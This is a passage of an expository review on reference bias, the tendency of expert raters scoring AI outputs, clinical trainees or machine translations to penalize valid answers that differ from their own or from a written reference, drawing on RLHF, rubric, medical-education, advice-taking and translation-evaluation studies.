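# Do expert raters penalize valid AI answers that differ from their own?

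## How expert scores are used, and what would count as bias

Developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request, need to know how good the output is. A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but it usually cannot check a treatment plan or a legal memo, so developers pay doctors and lawyers to judge those. An expert rater is someone trained in the subject who scores or compares outputs. Developers use these judgments in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and in training, where the judgments influence which kinds of output a model produces more often.

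Many professional questions have more than one valid answer, meaning an answer that competent people in the field would accept as correct or defensible, even if they would have answered differently. A rater may give an answer a lower score because it differs from the one the rater holds as the standard, even though it is equally good. This penalty is reference bias. It is difficult to identify mainly because a rater who gives a low score may have noticed that the answer is worse.

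### From one judgment to a benchmark or a trained model

A rater judges the output that a model returns in response to a prompt, which is a request from a user or tester. The rater can give the output a score, which is a number or label on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says only which of two outputs is better, without scoring either. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. The rater decides which criteria the output meets, and the weights determine how much each decision counts toward the score.

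Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the benchmark *GDPval* from the work of 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks they released publicly, an expert from the relevant occupation read the request and its attached files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, though style may still have revealed which model produced some of them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team used the results to calculate a win rate, which is how often a model's work beat a human professional's. They also trained a language model to make the comparisons in the experts' place, a role known as an LLM judge. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

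Expert scores affect training through several steps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers then adjust the language model so that it earns high predictions. In the reinforcement learning step, the model being trained (the policy) produces outputs, the reward model gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

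The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Every output has a hidden strength r, and the chance that a judge prefers output 1 to output 2 is

P(1 over 2) = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)).

Fitting means choosing the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. This procedure does not account for why a rater made each choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

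Developers can also turn expert judgment into a rubric instead of using a reward model. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), this extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method at Vanguard, the investment company, to train a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites on a scale from 0 to 2 and explained their reasons. The team distilled those reasons into a rubric with four weighted criteria, gave it to an LLM judge, and compared the judge's scores with expert labels they had held back. The judge then supplied part of the reward in training, and an automatic measure of search success supplied the rest. Training covered some 79,000 questions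 with eight rewrites each, so about 100 human judgments shaped the reward for more than 600,000 outputs, and any slant in those judgments would have affected the reward too.

### Where the ideal answer sits

The ideal answer is the one a rater has in mind as best, and it is often not written down. The GDPval raters compared pieces of work without an answer key, so any standard they applied was their own. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade open-text legal answers, that an expert working without a key can recognize a defensible solution that isn't in any key. But nobody else can inspect the expert's standard, and the expert may not be able to state it fully.

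The ideal answer can also be a written reference that a human or automatic grader compares responses with. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested training methods at the data company Scale AI, including one in which an LLM judge scored each response from 1 to 10 against a reference written by experts or stronger models. Nagl objects that a single reference commits the grader to one line of reasoning. He reports that on a benchmark of German legal case solutions, the LLM judge and the human graders disagreed most over presentation and over results reached by different reasoning from the reference's. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), a study of LLM judges, uses the term "solution fixation bias" for the general pattern in which the judge penalizes valid solutions that differ from the reference.

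A rubric can favor one answer even though it doesn't contain a complete one, because its criteria may come from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt based on the reference answer. If the reference recommends a particular drug, "recommends that drug" can easily become a criterion, and an output that recommends an equally good drug then loses those points.

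The ideal answer's influence on scores is also easier to detect when that answer is written down. An investigator can replace a written reference or rubric with another and see whether the scores change, but it is much harder to change a doctor's own idea of the ideal answer.

### A working model

A simple formula helps to keep the possible causes of a low score apart:

s_ij = q_j − L × d(y_j, a_i) − c_i + noise

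Here s_ij is the score that rater i gives to output j, and q_j is the quality of that output. The term d(y_j, a_i) is the distance between the output y_j and the rater's ideal answer a_i, and it is zero when the two match. L is the number of points the rater takes off per unit of distance. The rater's severity, c_i, is a tendency to score every output low. Reference bias means that L is above zero among valid answers. The definition is limited to valid answers because an output far from a correct answer is often wrong, and q_j already accounts for that.

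Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same person scored the same output again, and it can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The participants were few and were not expert raters, but the results are a reason to treat single judgments with some caution.

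The formula draws on two older models. The quality and severity terms come from many-facet Rasch measurement, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to human and LLM raters of summaries. In that study's notation, the log-odds of a rating one step higher are θ − ρ − δ − τ, where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring high on the aspect being rated, and τ the difficulty of that step on the scale. The model has no term for distance from an ideal answer, so a distance penalty will show up as unexplained error if raters hold different ideal answers, but will pass unnoticed into the quality estimate if they all hold the same one.

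The distance term comes from psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, which *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies to reward models. In Coombs's model, each person has an ideal point in a space of possible items and tends to prefer whichever item lies nearer to it. The model has no separate term for quality. That seems right for musical taste but wrong for treatment plans, which can be bad regardless of the rater's preferences, so the working model keeps both a quality term and a distance term.

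The model is still crude. L surely differs between raters, distance has no natural unit (a different drug and a different order of paragraphs both count as departures), and the score may drop suddenly once an output takes a different approach. These simplifications don't affect the arguments below very much.

Take an adult with newly diagnosed, uncomplicated high blood pressure. One model output recommends starting with a calcium channel blocker, another with an ACE inhibitor. Both are standard first choices, so give both plans a quality of 8 out of 10. Doctor A would have prescribed the calcium channel blocker and Doctor B the ACE inhibitor. Let the distance be 0 when the plan matches the doctor's own and 1 when it does not, let L be 2 for both doctors, and let Doctor B be one point more severe. Without noise, the scores are:

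| | Calcium channel blocker plan | ACE inhibitor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8 | 6 |
| Doctor B | 5 | 7 |

Doctor B's severity lowers both plans' scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. Pairwise comparisons would therefore remove the effect of severity, but Doctor A would still choose the first plan and Doctor B the second. The training method Bansal and colleagues use also cancels a constant deduction, because it measures each output's reward against the average for other outputs to the same prompt. It does not cancel the distance penalty, because that penalty applies to only some valid outputs.

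Averaging the two doctors' scores gives each plan 6.5, which is fair to both plans only because the doctors are evenly split. If nine doctors shared A's preference and one shared B's, and all were equally lenient, the ACE inhibitor plan would average 6.2 and the other plan 7.8, so the ACE inhibitor plan would look worse for no medical reason.

### Why resemblance to the reference proves little

Better outputs will tend to resemble a good reference answer even if no rater rewards the resemblance, because a good reference contains what a good answer ought to contain. So a finding that outputs closer to the reference scored higher does not by itself show reference bias. References do carry information about quality. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on an LLM judge's scores, and the model reached 31.7% on a set of medical conversations when the judge had a reference answer and 23.9% when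 it didn't.

Suppose four outputs have quality 9, 8, 7 and 6 and lie at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the reference. A rater with L = 0 gives them 9, 8, 7 and 6, and a rater with L = 1 gives them 9, 7, 5 and 3. Score and distance have a correlation of −1 for both raters, so the correlation does not distinguish them. The second rater's scores fall more steeply, but the slope depends on both L and how fast quality declines with distance, and the investigator does not observe quality.

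The correlation can also hide a real penalty for answers that differ from the reference. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers preferred the models' outputs to the reference texts supplied with the datasets. When references are that weak, answers that resemble them may be worse and score lower for that reason, which could offset the penalty in the correlation.

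The same study had this problem with another trait, assertiveness. Assertive outputs got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell from that figure whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers came across as assertive. To investigate further, they instructed models to write assertively or cautiously, checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves, and found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive ones.

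### Changing the reference

For reference bias, the corresponding intervention is to hold the output fixed and change the reference. Let a rater score output y once with reference a and once with reference a′. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

s − s′ = −L × [d(y, a) − d(y, a′)] + noise.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the output's quality and the rater's severity, because both scores come from the same rater judging the same output. Suppose Doctor A scores the ACE inhibitor plan beside a reference that recommends a calcium channel blocker, treats that reference as the standard, and gives the plan a 6. Doctor A gives the same plan an 8 when the reference recommends an ACE inhibitor. The distance differs by 1 and the score by 2, so we can calculate that L is 2 without knowing how good the plan is.

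In practice, Doctor A would remember the plan the second time. Investigators can instead randomly assign raters to groups and give each group a different reference, as translation researchers have done. Differences in raters' severity then cancel out on average, but the groups have to be large enough to keep chance differences small.

The test needs two valid references of about equal quality. Even then, a rater can learn something from a reference. A doctor who did not know that ACE inhibitors are a standard first choice may, with good reason, raise the score of a plan that uses them after reading this in the reference, because the doctor's estimate of the plan's quality has changed. Including some plainly wrong outputs helps, since their scores should stay low under either reference.

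A test with written references also measures only how written references affect scores. To study the effect of a rater's own unwritten answer, an investigator can record what each doctor would have prescribed and then have all of them score the same plans. In the table, Doctor A's preference for the first plan is 8 − 6 = 2 and Doctor B's is 5 − 7 = −2. The difference between these preferences is 4. Quality and severity cancel out of this difference if both doctors see the same quality in each plan, but they may not. Doctor B may have treated many patients who did badly on calcium channel blockers, in which case the low score reflects experience, well founded or not.

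### When a low mark is justified

Small changes to the case would justify a low mark. If the patient is pregnant, the ACE inhibitor plan is wrong, because these drugs can harm the fetus. If the prompt tells the model to follow a hospital protocol that starts with a calcium channel blocker, the ACE inhibitor plan fails the task, however sound it would be elsewhere. If the patient's ankles already swell, the calcium channel blocker is the weaker choice, since swelling is a common side effect, though a doctor could still defend it. These problems all belong in q, and a rater who takes points off for them has L = 0.

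German examination law makes a similar distinction. Nagl describes the candidate's *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. An examiner must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, but may give it fewer points than a stronger one. Most disputes will be about whether an answer is really weaker, because a rater who dislikes an unfamiliar answer will usually be able to name some drawback. Deciding whether two answers are equally good therefore requires evidence beyond the rater's own explanation, such as clinical guidelines or the views of experts who favor different answers.

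### Agreement statistics, and why disagreement is not yet bias

Studies of raters mostly report inter-rater agreement, how far different raters give the same output the same score, and a few statistics recur.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs, rather than from noise or differences between raters. Nagl reports that when 17 US law professors graded the same essays, the ICC was .58 for a single professor and .96 for the average of all 17. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes a consistency version, which ignores constant gaps between raters, from an absolute agreement version, which counts them. If the consistency version is clearly higher, some raters are systematically harsher than others.

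Kappa measures agreement between raters who assign categories such as pass and fail. It corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the formula as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). If two doctors agree on 80% of cases and chance would produce 50% agreement, their kappa is 0.6. A kappa of zero means that agreement is no better than chance.

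Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the outputs, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. It doesn't measure differences in severity, so if one rater scores every output three points lower than another, the correlation is still 1.

A low value on any of these shows that raters differ, but not why. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for reasons in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a response to a medical question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Physician identity, used as a proxy for severity, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. Any reference bias would be part of that remainder, along with all other differences in how physicians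 react to a particular response and inconsistency in their judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate these because no physician judged the same case twice.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine itself leaves the answer open. If reference bias caused much of the disagreement, one might expect a higher rate in those cases. The finding is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the physicians were checking single criteria and not scoring whole answers against their own.

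High agreement does not rule out reference bias either. If Doctor B were replaced by a colleague who trained with Doctor A, prefers the same drug and grades no more harshly, both would give the calcium channel blocker plan 8 and the ACE inhibitor plan 6. They would agree perfectly, but each would have taken two points off a valid answer because it differed from their own.

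## How raters come to use their own answer as the yardstick

A doctor who scores a treatment plan will usually have a view on how to treat the patient, and may form it before reading the plan. Doctor A, for example, might read the blood pressure case, settle on a calcium channel blocker, notice that the model's plan uses an ACE inhibitor instead, and give the plan 6 out of 10. Reference bias could arise this way, although solving a problem yourself is also a good way to find errors in someone else's solution.

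An investigator can't see most of this sequence, but can see the case, the plan and the score of 6. If Doctor A writes down a prescription before seeing the plan, the investigator can also see the answer Doctor A had settled on, and if Doctor A explains the score aloud, the investigator hears a partial account of the comparison. The investigator still has to infer whether the difference caused the lower score, because Doctor A might have noticed the other drug but taken points off for a missing follow-up appointment. Studies of clinical teaching have recorded raters' explanations, and experiments on advice have recorded people's own answers and how they responded to different ones. Together they cover most of the sequence, though in settings quite different from AI evaluation.

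### Doctors who compare trainees with themselves

In *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011) studied 44 doctors who taught residents (doctors in specialist training) at 16 internal medicine programs in the eastern United States. Each doctor watched four videos and two live encounters in which a resident followed a script and an actor played the patient. The scripts made the resident's performance unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior. After each encounter, the doctors rated the resident's skills from 1 to 9 on a standard form and explained their ratings in an interview. The team coded 85 of the 260 interviews for recurring themes.

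Many of the doctors judged the resident against their own practice as they saw it. One said of a resident who walked in and announced bad news, "I would never do that." Another kept wondering whether they did a given thing themselves and, if not, whether it was fair to expect it of someone junior. So when raters compare a resident with themselves, they may also give a higher score if they share the resident's fault.

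The doctors also used other yardsticks, such as residents at the same stage or the patient's safety, and many switched between them during a single encounter. They rarely used published frameworks for good clinical practice, and some could point only to a gut feeling. One doctor said that connecting with a patient is something "10 people can do in 10 different ways", but that this resident was not doing it in any of them. That doctor accepted a range of valid approaches and marked the resident down for using none of them, which is sound judgment. Reference bias would mean marking down a resident for using a valid approach that differed from the doctor's own.

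Kogan and colleagues wrote that they were struck by how often the doctors used themselves as the standard, but they gave no count. The doctors explained their ratings after making them, so some explanations may be justifications they thought of later. Because the scripts contained real errors, a doctor who said "I would never do that" may have been right to take points off. The interviews are good evidence that raters compare trainees with themselves, but much weaker evidence that valid performances lose points as a result.

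In *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments*, Meyer, Harvey and colleagues (2022) asked nine physicians to think aloud while watching 20-minute videos of medical students interviewing and examining an actor playing a patient. Each physician watched one student they had taught over the previous 18 months and one they had never observed, and judged how much supervision each student needed. The researchers paused the video at each judgment, or after four minutes without one, and asked what the physician was thinking. One physician would have moved the patient to a chair for the interview to make it more relaxing, which sounds like a preference that another competent doctor need not share.

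Such remarks were uncommon. Of 764 coded remarks, 504 concerned the student's performance and only 20 concerned the physician's own preference or way of doing the task. Those 20 came up in six of the nine sessions with unfamiliar students and three of the nine with familiar ones. Scoring an AI output is perhaps more like rating an unfamiliar student, but nine physicians are too few to support a firm conclusion from this difference.

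The count of 20 probably understates how often raters compared students with themselves. The researchers classed "they failed to listen to the heart" as a remark about the student's behavior, but a physician who says this has a view of what the student should have done. That view may come from a guideline or from personal habit. Thinking aloud also misses comparisons that raters make without noticing. But a physician can mention a personal preference without letting it affect the rating.

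Psychologists have found the same habit outside medicine. Dunning and Hayes (1996), in *Evidence for Egocentric Comparison in Social Judgment*, asked why people disagree about the traits and abilities of others. In the first of three studies, 71% of participants reported comparing the other person's behavior with their own. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) describe a related tendency for people to give more importance to leadership qualities they see in themselves, whether ambition and persistence or pleasantness and friendliness.

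If expert raters do this too, their own strengths will affect how large a difference seems. A doctor who takes pride in careful follow-up may see a short follow-up section as a serious departure and a different drug as a minor one, while a colleague may see the reverse. Two raters could then penalize different outputs even if they would prescribe the same treatment.

### From a difference to a number

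Raters often interpret what they see before they score it. In one of Kogan and colleagues' videos, a resident stood with folded arms while telling a patient about a new cancer diagnosis. One doctor concluded that the resident couldn't wait to leave the room. Another guessed that he had little practice at giving bad news and would do better next time. Many of the doctors didn't realize they were making inferences, and they rarely checked them even in live encounters, where they could have asked the resident.

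Raters seem likely to make a similar inference about AI outputs. A doctor who sees an unexpected drug may conclude that the model overlooked the usual one and take points off for the oversight. The doctor believes the deduction is for quality, but guessed at the oversight because the drug was unexpected.

The doctors also had no common way of reaching a score. Some averaged the separate skills. Others would not let a kind manner make up for incompetence, or gave more weight to what they saw as the purpose of the encounter. One doctor could distinguish only about four levels on the nine-point scale. Another gave every satisfactory resident a 6 to avoid a conversation about why a 5 was not a 6. L, the deduction per unit of distance, would therefore vary even among raters who noticed the same difference, and one might deduct two points where another deducted none. Experts don't have to discuss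 a score with a language model face to face, so they lack that doctor's reason for leniency and may grade models more harshly than trainees.

### Stricter ratings from more skilled doctors

The same doctors also saw eight actor-patients themselves. *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (2010) compares their performance with the ratings they gave to the four videos. Doctors who took better histories gave lower ratings for interviewing (a correlation of −0.55) and organization (−0.35). Doctors with higher scores for conducting the encounter also rated residents more strictly (correlations between −0.36 and −0.42). Experience was unrelated to the ratings. In a conference report on the project, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) state that they had predicted the link between skill and strictness. With 44 doctors, the correlation of −0.55 is compatible with a true value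 anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.7.

Better doctors' lower scores look like severity but may simply reflect accuracy, because a skilled doctor notices mistakes that a weaker one misses. They could also come from self-comparison. If all the residents perform below the level of the best doctors, a better doctor who uses their own performance as the yardstick will find every resident further from it. Penalizing that distance would lower all the scores together, which would look just like severity. To separate accuracy from self-comparison, the doctors would have to rate performances as good as their own but different in approach, and the scripts varied mainly in how well the resident did.

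Better skills at least give the rater a better yardstick. In *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing trainees, Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017) advise programs to choose observers for their clinical skill, or to train them. One reason is that faculty so often use themselves as the standard and can pass their own gaps on to learners. The recommendations accept some personal emphasis. For example, an expert in patient-centered interviewing may give it heavy weight, which can be helpful if good evidence supports the practice.

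### How much weight a different answer gets

Experiments on advice measure how people treat an answer that differs from their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a pattern they called egocentric discounting. Participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. An adviser could also lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

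Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one from another student, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv measured the weight of advice as

w = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|,

which is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if the person adopts it. In his sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The average weight in the experiment was 0.27, which would move this student to about 1885. Equal weighting would give 1867 or 1868, and the canal opened in 1869. The example is unusually neat, but the advisers in the experiment were about as accurate as the people they advised, and Yaniv calculated that the best weight averaged 0.44.

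Two further experiments varied the distance between the advice and the student's estimate. In one, with 48 students, a computer picked real estimates by other people, about 24 years away on average for near advice and 94 for far advice. In the other, with 76 students, it added or subtracted a set number of years. Yaniv split each group in half by the accuracy of the initial estimates. The average weights were:

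| | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more accurate students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less accurate students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Constructed advice, more accurate students | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Constructed advice, less accurate students | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, the more accurate students gave less weight to advice the further it lay from their own estimate. Yaniv thinks this happens because people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's, and people who know more can recall more reasons. He doubts that pride or commitment caused it, because the students answered in private and earned money for accuracy.

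*Seeking advice*, a later paper on how people sample opinions, calls the underweighting of other people's estimates the most consistent finding on how people use advice. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, pointed out that Yaniv's three distance categories could hide the shape of the relationship between distance and weight, and ran six experiments over a finer range of distances. People gave little weight to far advice, but also to very near advice, because when the advice almost matched their own estimate they often kept that estimate and became more confident in it. Although people moved a smaller fraction of the way toward far advice, they moved further in absolute terms.

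This suggests that raters may not notice small departures from the ideal answer, so the penalty probably does not rise steadily with distance. An output that matches a rater's answer might also make the rater surer of that answer before seeing the next output.

Weighting advice still differs considerably from scoring an output. The students never graded their advisers, and a person can move only a little toward an opinion while thinking it respectable. The students also saw only numbers, whereas a treatment plan usually comes with reasons. If Yaniv's explanation is right, those reasons ought to weaken the effect, because the rater can read the case for the other answer. But discounting may have worse consequences in scoring. By Yaniv's calculation, an extra 0.17 of weight on the advice would have reduced the students' errors by only a few percent, so they lost little by discounting it. When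 a rater discounts an output, the whole deduction comes off the output's score.

### When a different answer is a sign of error

Giving less weight to a distant opinion can be rational. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is from their initial opinion?*, show that this can happen when people know their own competence better than the adviser's, because advice far from their own estimate is then a reason to think the adviser less competent. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting others too easily can have serious consequences.

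An example shows how far this defense extends to scoring. Suppose a question has one right answer, the doctor finds it 90% of the time and the model 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The model is right and the doctor wrong in 7% of cases, the doctor is right and the model wrong in 27%, and both are wrong in 3%. So when their answers differ, the model is right in 7 cases out of 37, or 19%, and the doctor has good reason to be suspicious of the model's answer before looking any further.

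Now suppose the question has two valid answers, and that the doctor and the model are each equally likely to give either one when they answer validly. Both answer validly in 63% of cases, and in half of those their answers differ. A model answer that differs from the doctor's is now valid 56% of the time, so a doctor who has learned from single-answer questions that disagreement means error will be much too suspicious. A doctor with an outdated idea of the model will also be too suspicious. If the model, like the doctor, is now right 90% of the time, a differing model answer is right in 47% of cases even when there is only one right answer.

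In all these cases, the difference between the rater's answer and the AI's is only a clue to quality. Once the doctor has checked the plan and found it sound, the difference is no longer evidence of lower quality, and any remaining deduction for it is reference bias.

Expertise could make this worse, since someone who is usually right is used to treating disagreement as the other person's mistake. Yaniv suggests something similar about his more accurate students, though their distrust of advice was partly justified. In the experiment with real estimates, they were off by an average of 35 years before seeing any advice, compared with 64 for the others, and advice reduced their error by only 6%, compared with 27%. Both groups were also undergraduates, split at the median, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts and novices in a profession. The clinical ratings are weak evidence too.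 Stricter ratings were associated with skill but not with years of experience, which counts slightly against the idea that long habit makes raters rigid. But a strict rater may still be open to different approaches.

### Whether answering first matters

If raters judge other answers against their own, it might help not to ask for their own answer before scoring. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested a related idea with calorie estimates. In the first study, one group of students saw the name of a food, estimated its calories, read five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. A "blindfolded" group read six estimates without knowing what the food was. The blindfolded students were off by an average of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the other group, who kept their initial estimate in 52.5% of cases.

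The second study didn't ask students for an initial estimate. Those who knew the food read six estimates and then answered, and their average error was again 76, against 66 for a blindfolded group. So students who could form an opinion did no better when they weren't asked to state it. This suggests that knowing the question was enough to raise their error, although the comparison is between two separate samples and can't rule out a small effect of stating an answer.

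In a third study, the order of information did matter. Students first made an estimate from other people's opinions, without knowing the name of the food, and then learned the name. They changed their estimates in about 80% of cases, but their average error was still only 66, compared with 78 for students who had known the name from the start. They became more confident after learning the name, but their accuracy did not improve.

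Nobody can blindfold an expert rater in this way, because a doctor has to read the case to judge the plan. A doctor who reads about a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure will probably think of a drug whether or not the form asks for one. If the calorie results apply to doctors, leaving out the request for a written answer will do little to stop them from using their own answer as the yardstick. But the results may not apply completely, because the students had no reputation at stake in their guesses, whereas a specialist who has just written down a prescription may feel some need to defend it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which participants who first chose one of three options made poorer use of what other group members told them. Choosing between drugs is closer to that task than to guessing calories.

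A direct test would randomly assign doctors either to write their own prescription before reading a set of valid plans or to read the plans without doing so. The investigators would need to record each doctor's usual choice weeks earlier, because reading the plans could change it. They could then compare how many points each group took off plans that differed from that choice. They should also include plans with planted errors, because doctors who write their own prescription first may penalize valid alternatives more but also catch more dangerous mistakes. Anyone choosing between the two procedures would need to know the size of both effects.

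## What happens when the reference answer is changed

Most sentences have several correct translations, so researchers can test directly for reference bias by giving each group of raters the same machine translation but a different human translation as the reference.

Raters normally see either the source text or a reference translation when they judge a machine translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) calls either one a "translation hint". Raters who work from a reference don't need to know the source language, so they are much easier to recruit.

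### Four references for the same translations

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) used Chinese news sentences that four professional teams and ten machine systems had translated into English. They chose 100 sentences whose machine translation resembled some of the human versions much more than others. This made any effect easier to detect, but probably also larger than it would be for ordinary sentences.

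Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or language researchers, rated the 100 machine translations. Each of four groups of five used a different human translation as the reference, without seeing the Chinese text. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five other raters, who knew both languages, compared the machine translations with the Chinese text instead.

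The four groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. To compare agreement within and between groups, Fomicheva and Specia repeatedly drew 20 pairs of raters who shared a reference and 20 pairs who didn't, and averaged each set's kappas. They also calculated a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

| | Different references | Same reference | Chinese source |
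|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.336 |
| Weighted kappa, ignoring one-point gaps | 0.597 | 0.662 | 0.643 |

Raters given the same reference agreed slightly more on every measure than raters given different ones. The reported 99% confidence intervals for the first two kappas were ±0.01 and did not overlap. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the raters, and recommended that raters compare translations with the source.

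In one example, the machine had written "But all this is beyond the control of you." The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average. Two other groups, one with the reference "However, you cannot choose yourself" and the other with "However, not everything is up to you to decide", gave it 2.0.

The reference in this example, "not everything is up to you", implies that some things are, while the machine translation means that nothing is. The raters had to judge how much of the reference's meaning the translation expressed, so a low score was reasonable. It was still unfair to the translation, which is clumsy but close to the Chinese. A penalty that looks like plain reference bias can therefore come from the instructions, even if the raters follow them carefully.

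### The alleged errors

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reran the analysis from the released code and disputed the conclusion. Their main objections concern how the confidence intervals were calculated, a method that most resembled a bootstrap. In a standard bootstrap, the analyst draws as many rater pairs as the data contain, allowing repeats, and averages their kappas. The analyst does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 99% of the averages form the 99% interval.

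Ma and colleagues found four departures from this procedure. The limits enclosed much less of the distribution than the stated 99%. The code drew only 50 samples instead of the 100 reported in the paper. It drew without replacement, so no pair could appear twice in a sample. Each sample had 20 pairs, although 40 pairs shared a reference and 150 did not. When Ma and colleagues corrected only the limits, even the 95% intervals overlapped, and the intervals still overlapped after all four corrections.

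The limits probably mattered most. Drawing pairs without replacement makes an interval too narrow, and drawing too few makes it too wide. For the 40 same-reference pairs, these errors almost cancel. All 190 pairs also come from the same 20 raters, so one erratic rater affects 19 pairs, and no correction to how the pairs are resampled removes this problem.

The fifth objection was that average kappas can hide how much individual pairs vary. Ma and colleagues compared every same-reference pair with every different-reference pair and found a significant difference in kappa in 13% of the comparisons. The rate was 12% when they compared same-reference pairs with each other, and also 12% when they compared different-reference pairs with each other. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a kappa from 100 items has a standard error of very roughly 0.06, so comparisons of single pairs would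 mostly miss a gap of 0.034.

Finally, Fomicheva and Specia raised the objection that the groups' average scores might differ because raters differ. The four group averages spanned 0.76 points, while the averages of the five individuals within each group, who shared a reference, spanned 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because an average over five people should vary less than one person's average. The individual ranges suggest a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters, so chance alone would typically spread four averages of five raters over about 0.3 points, less than half of the observed 0.76.

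The groups' scores probably differed by more than chance, but not in the way a penalty for different wording would predict. BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference, gives a rough measure of closeness. The group shown the reference with the lowest BLEU score (0.106) gave the highest scores, and the group shown one of the closest references (0.165) gave the lowest. Perhaps one group was stricter, since Fomicheva and Specia don't say that raters were assigned at random, or perhaps some references contained more detail that the translations missed.

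The reanalysis therefore does not support the claim of strong bias. A small gap in agreement remains in the expected direction, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out. The reanalysis also did not establish that the reference had no effect, because overlapping intervals do not show that two averages are equal.

### A second test with corrected translations

Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which professional translators corrected machine translations using the source but no reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine made a mistake, so a rater comparing the two has no valid differences to penalize. Some raters scored the machine translations against these corrected versions, and others scored them against an ordinary, independently written reference. A correct translation worded differently from the ordinary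 reference should score well against its corrected version and badly against that reference.

The test covered the same 100 Chinese-English translations and another 70 from English to Spanish. Crowdworkers rated them from 0 to 100. After checks for careless work, each translation had at least 15 ratings in each condition. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese-English and 0.854 for English-Spanish. BLEU scores against the ordinary reference correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 for Chinese-English and 0.588 for English-Spanish.

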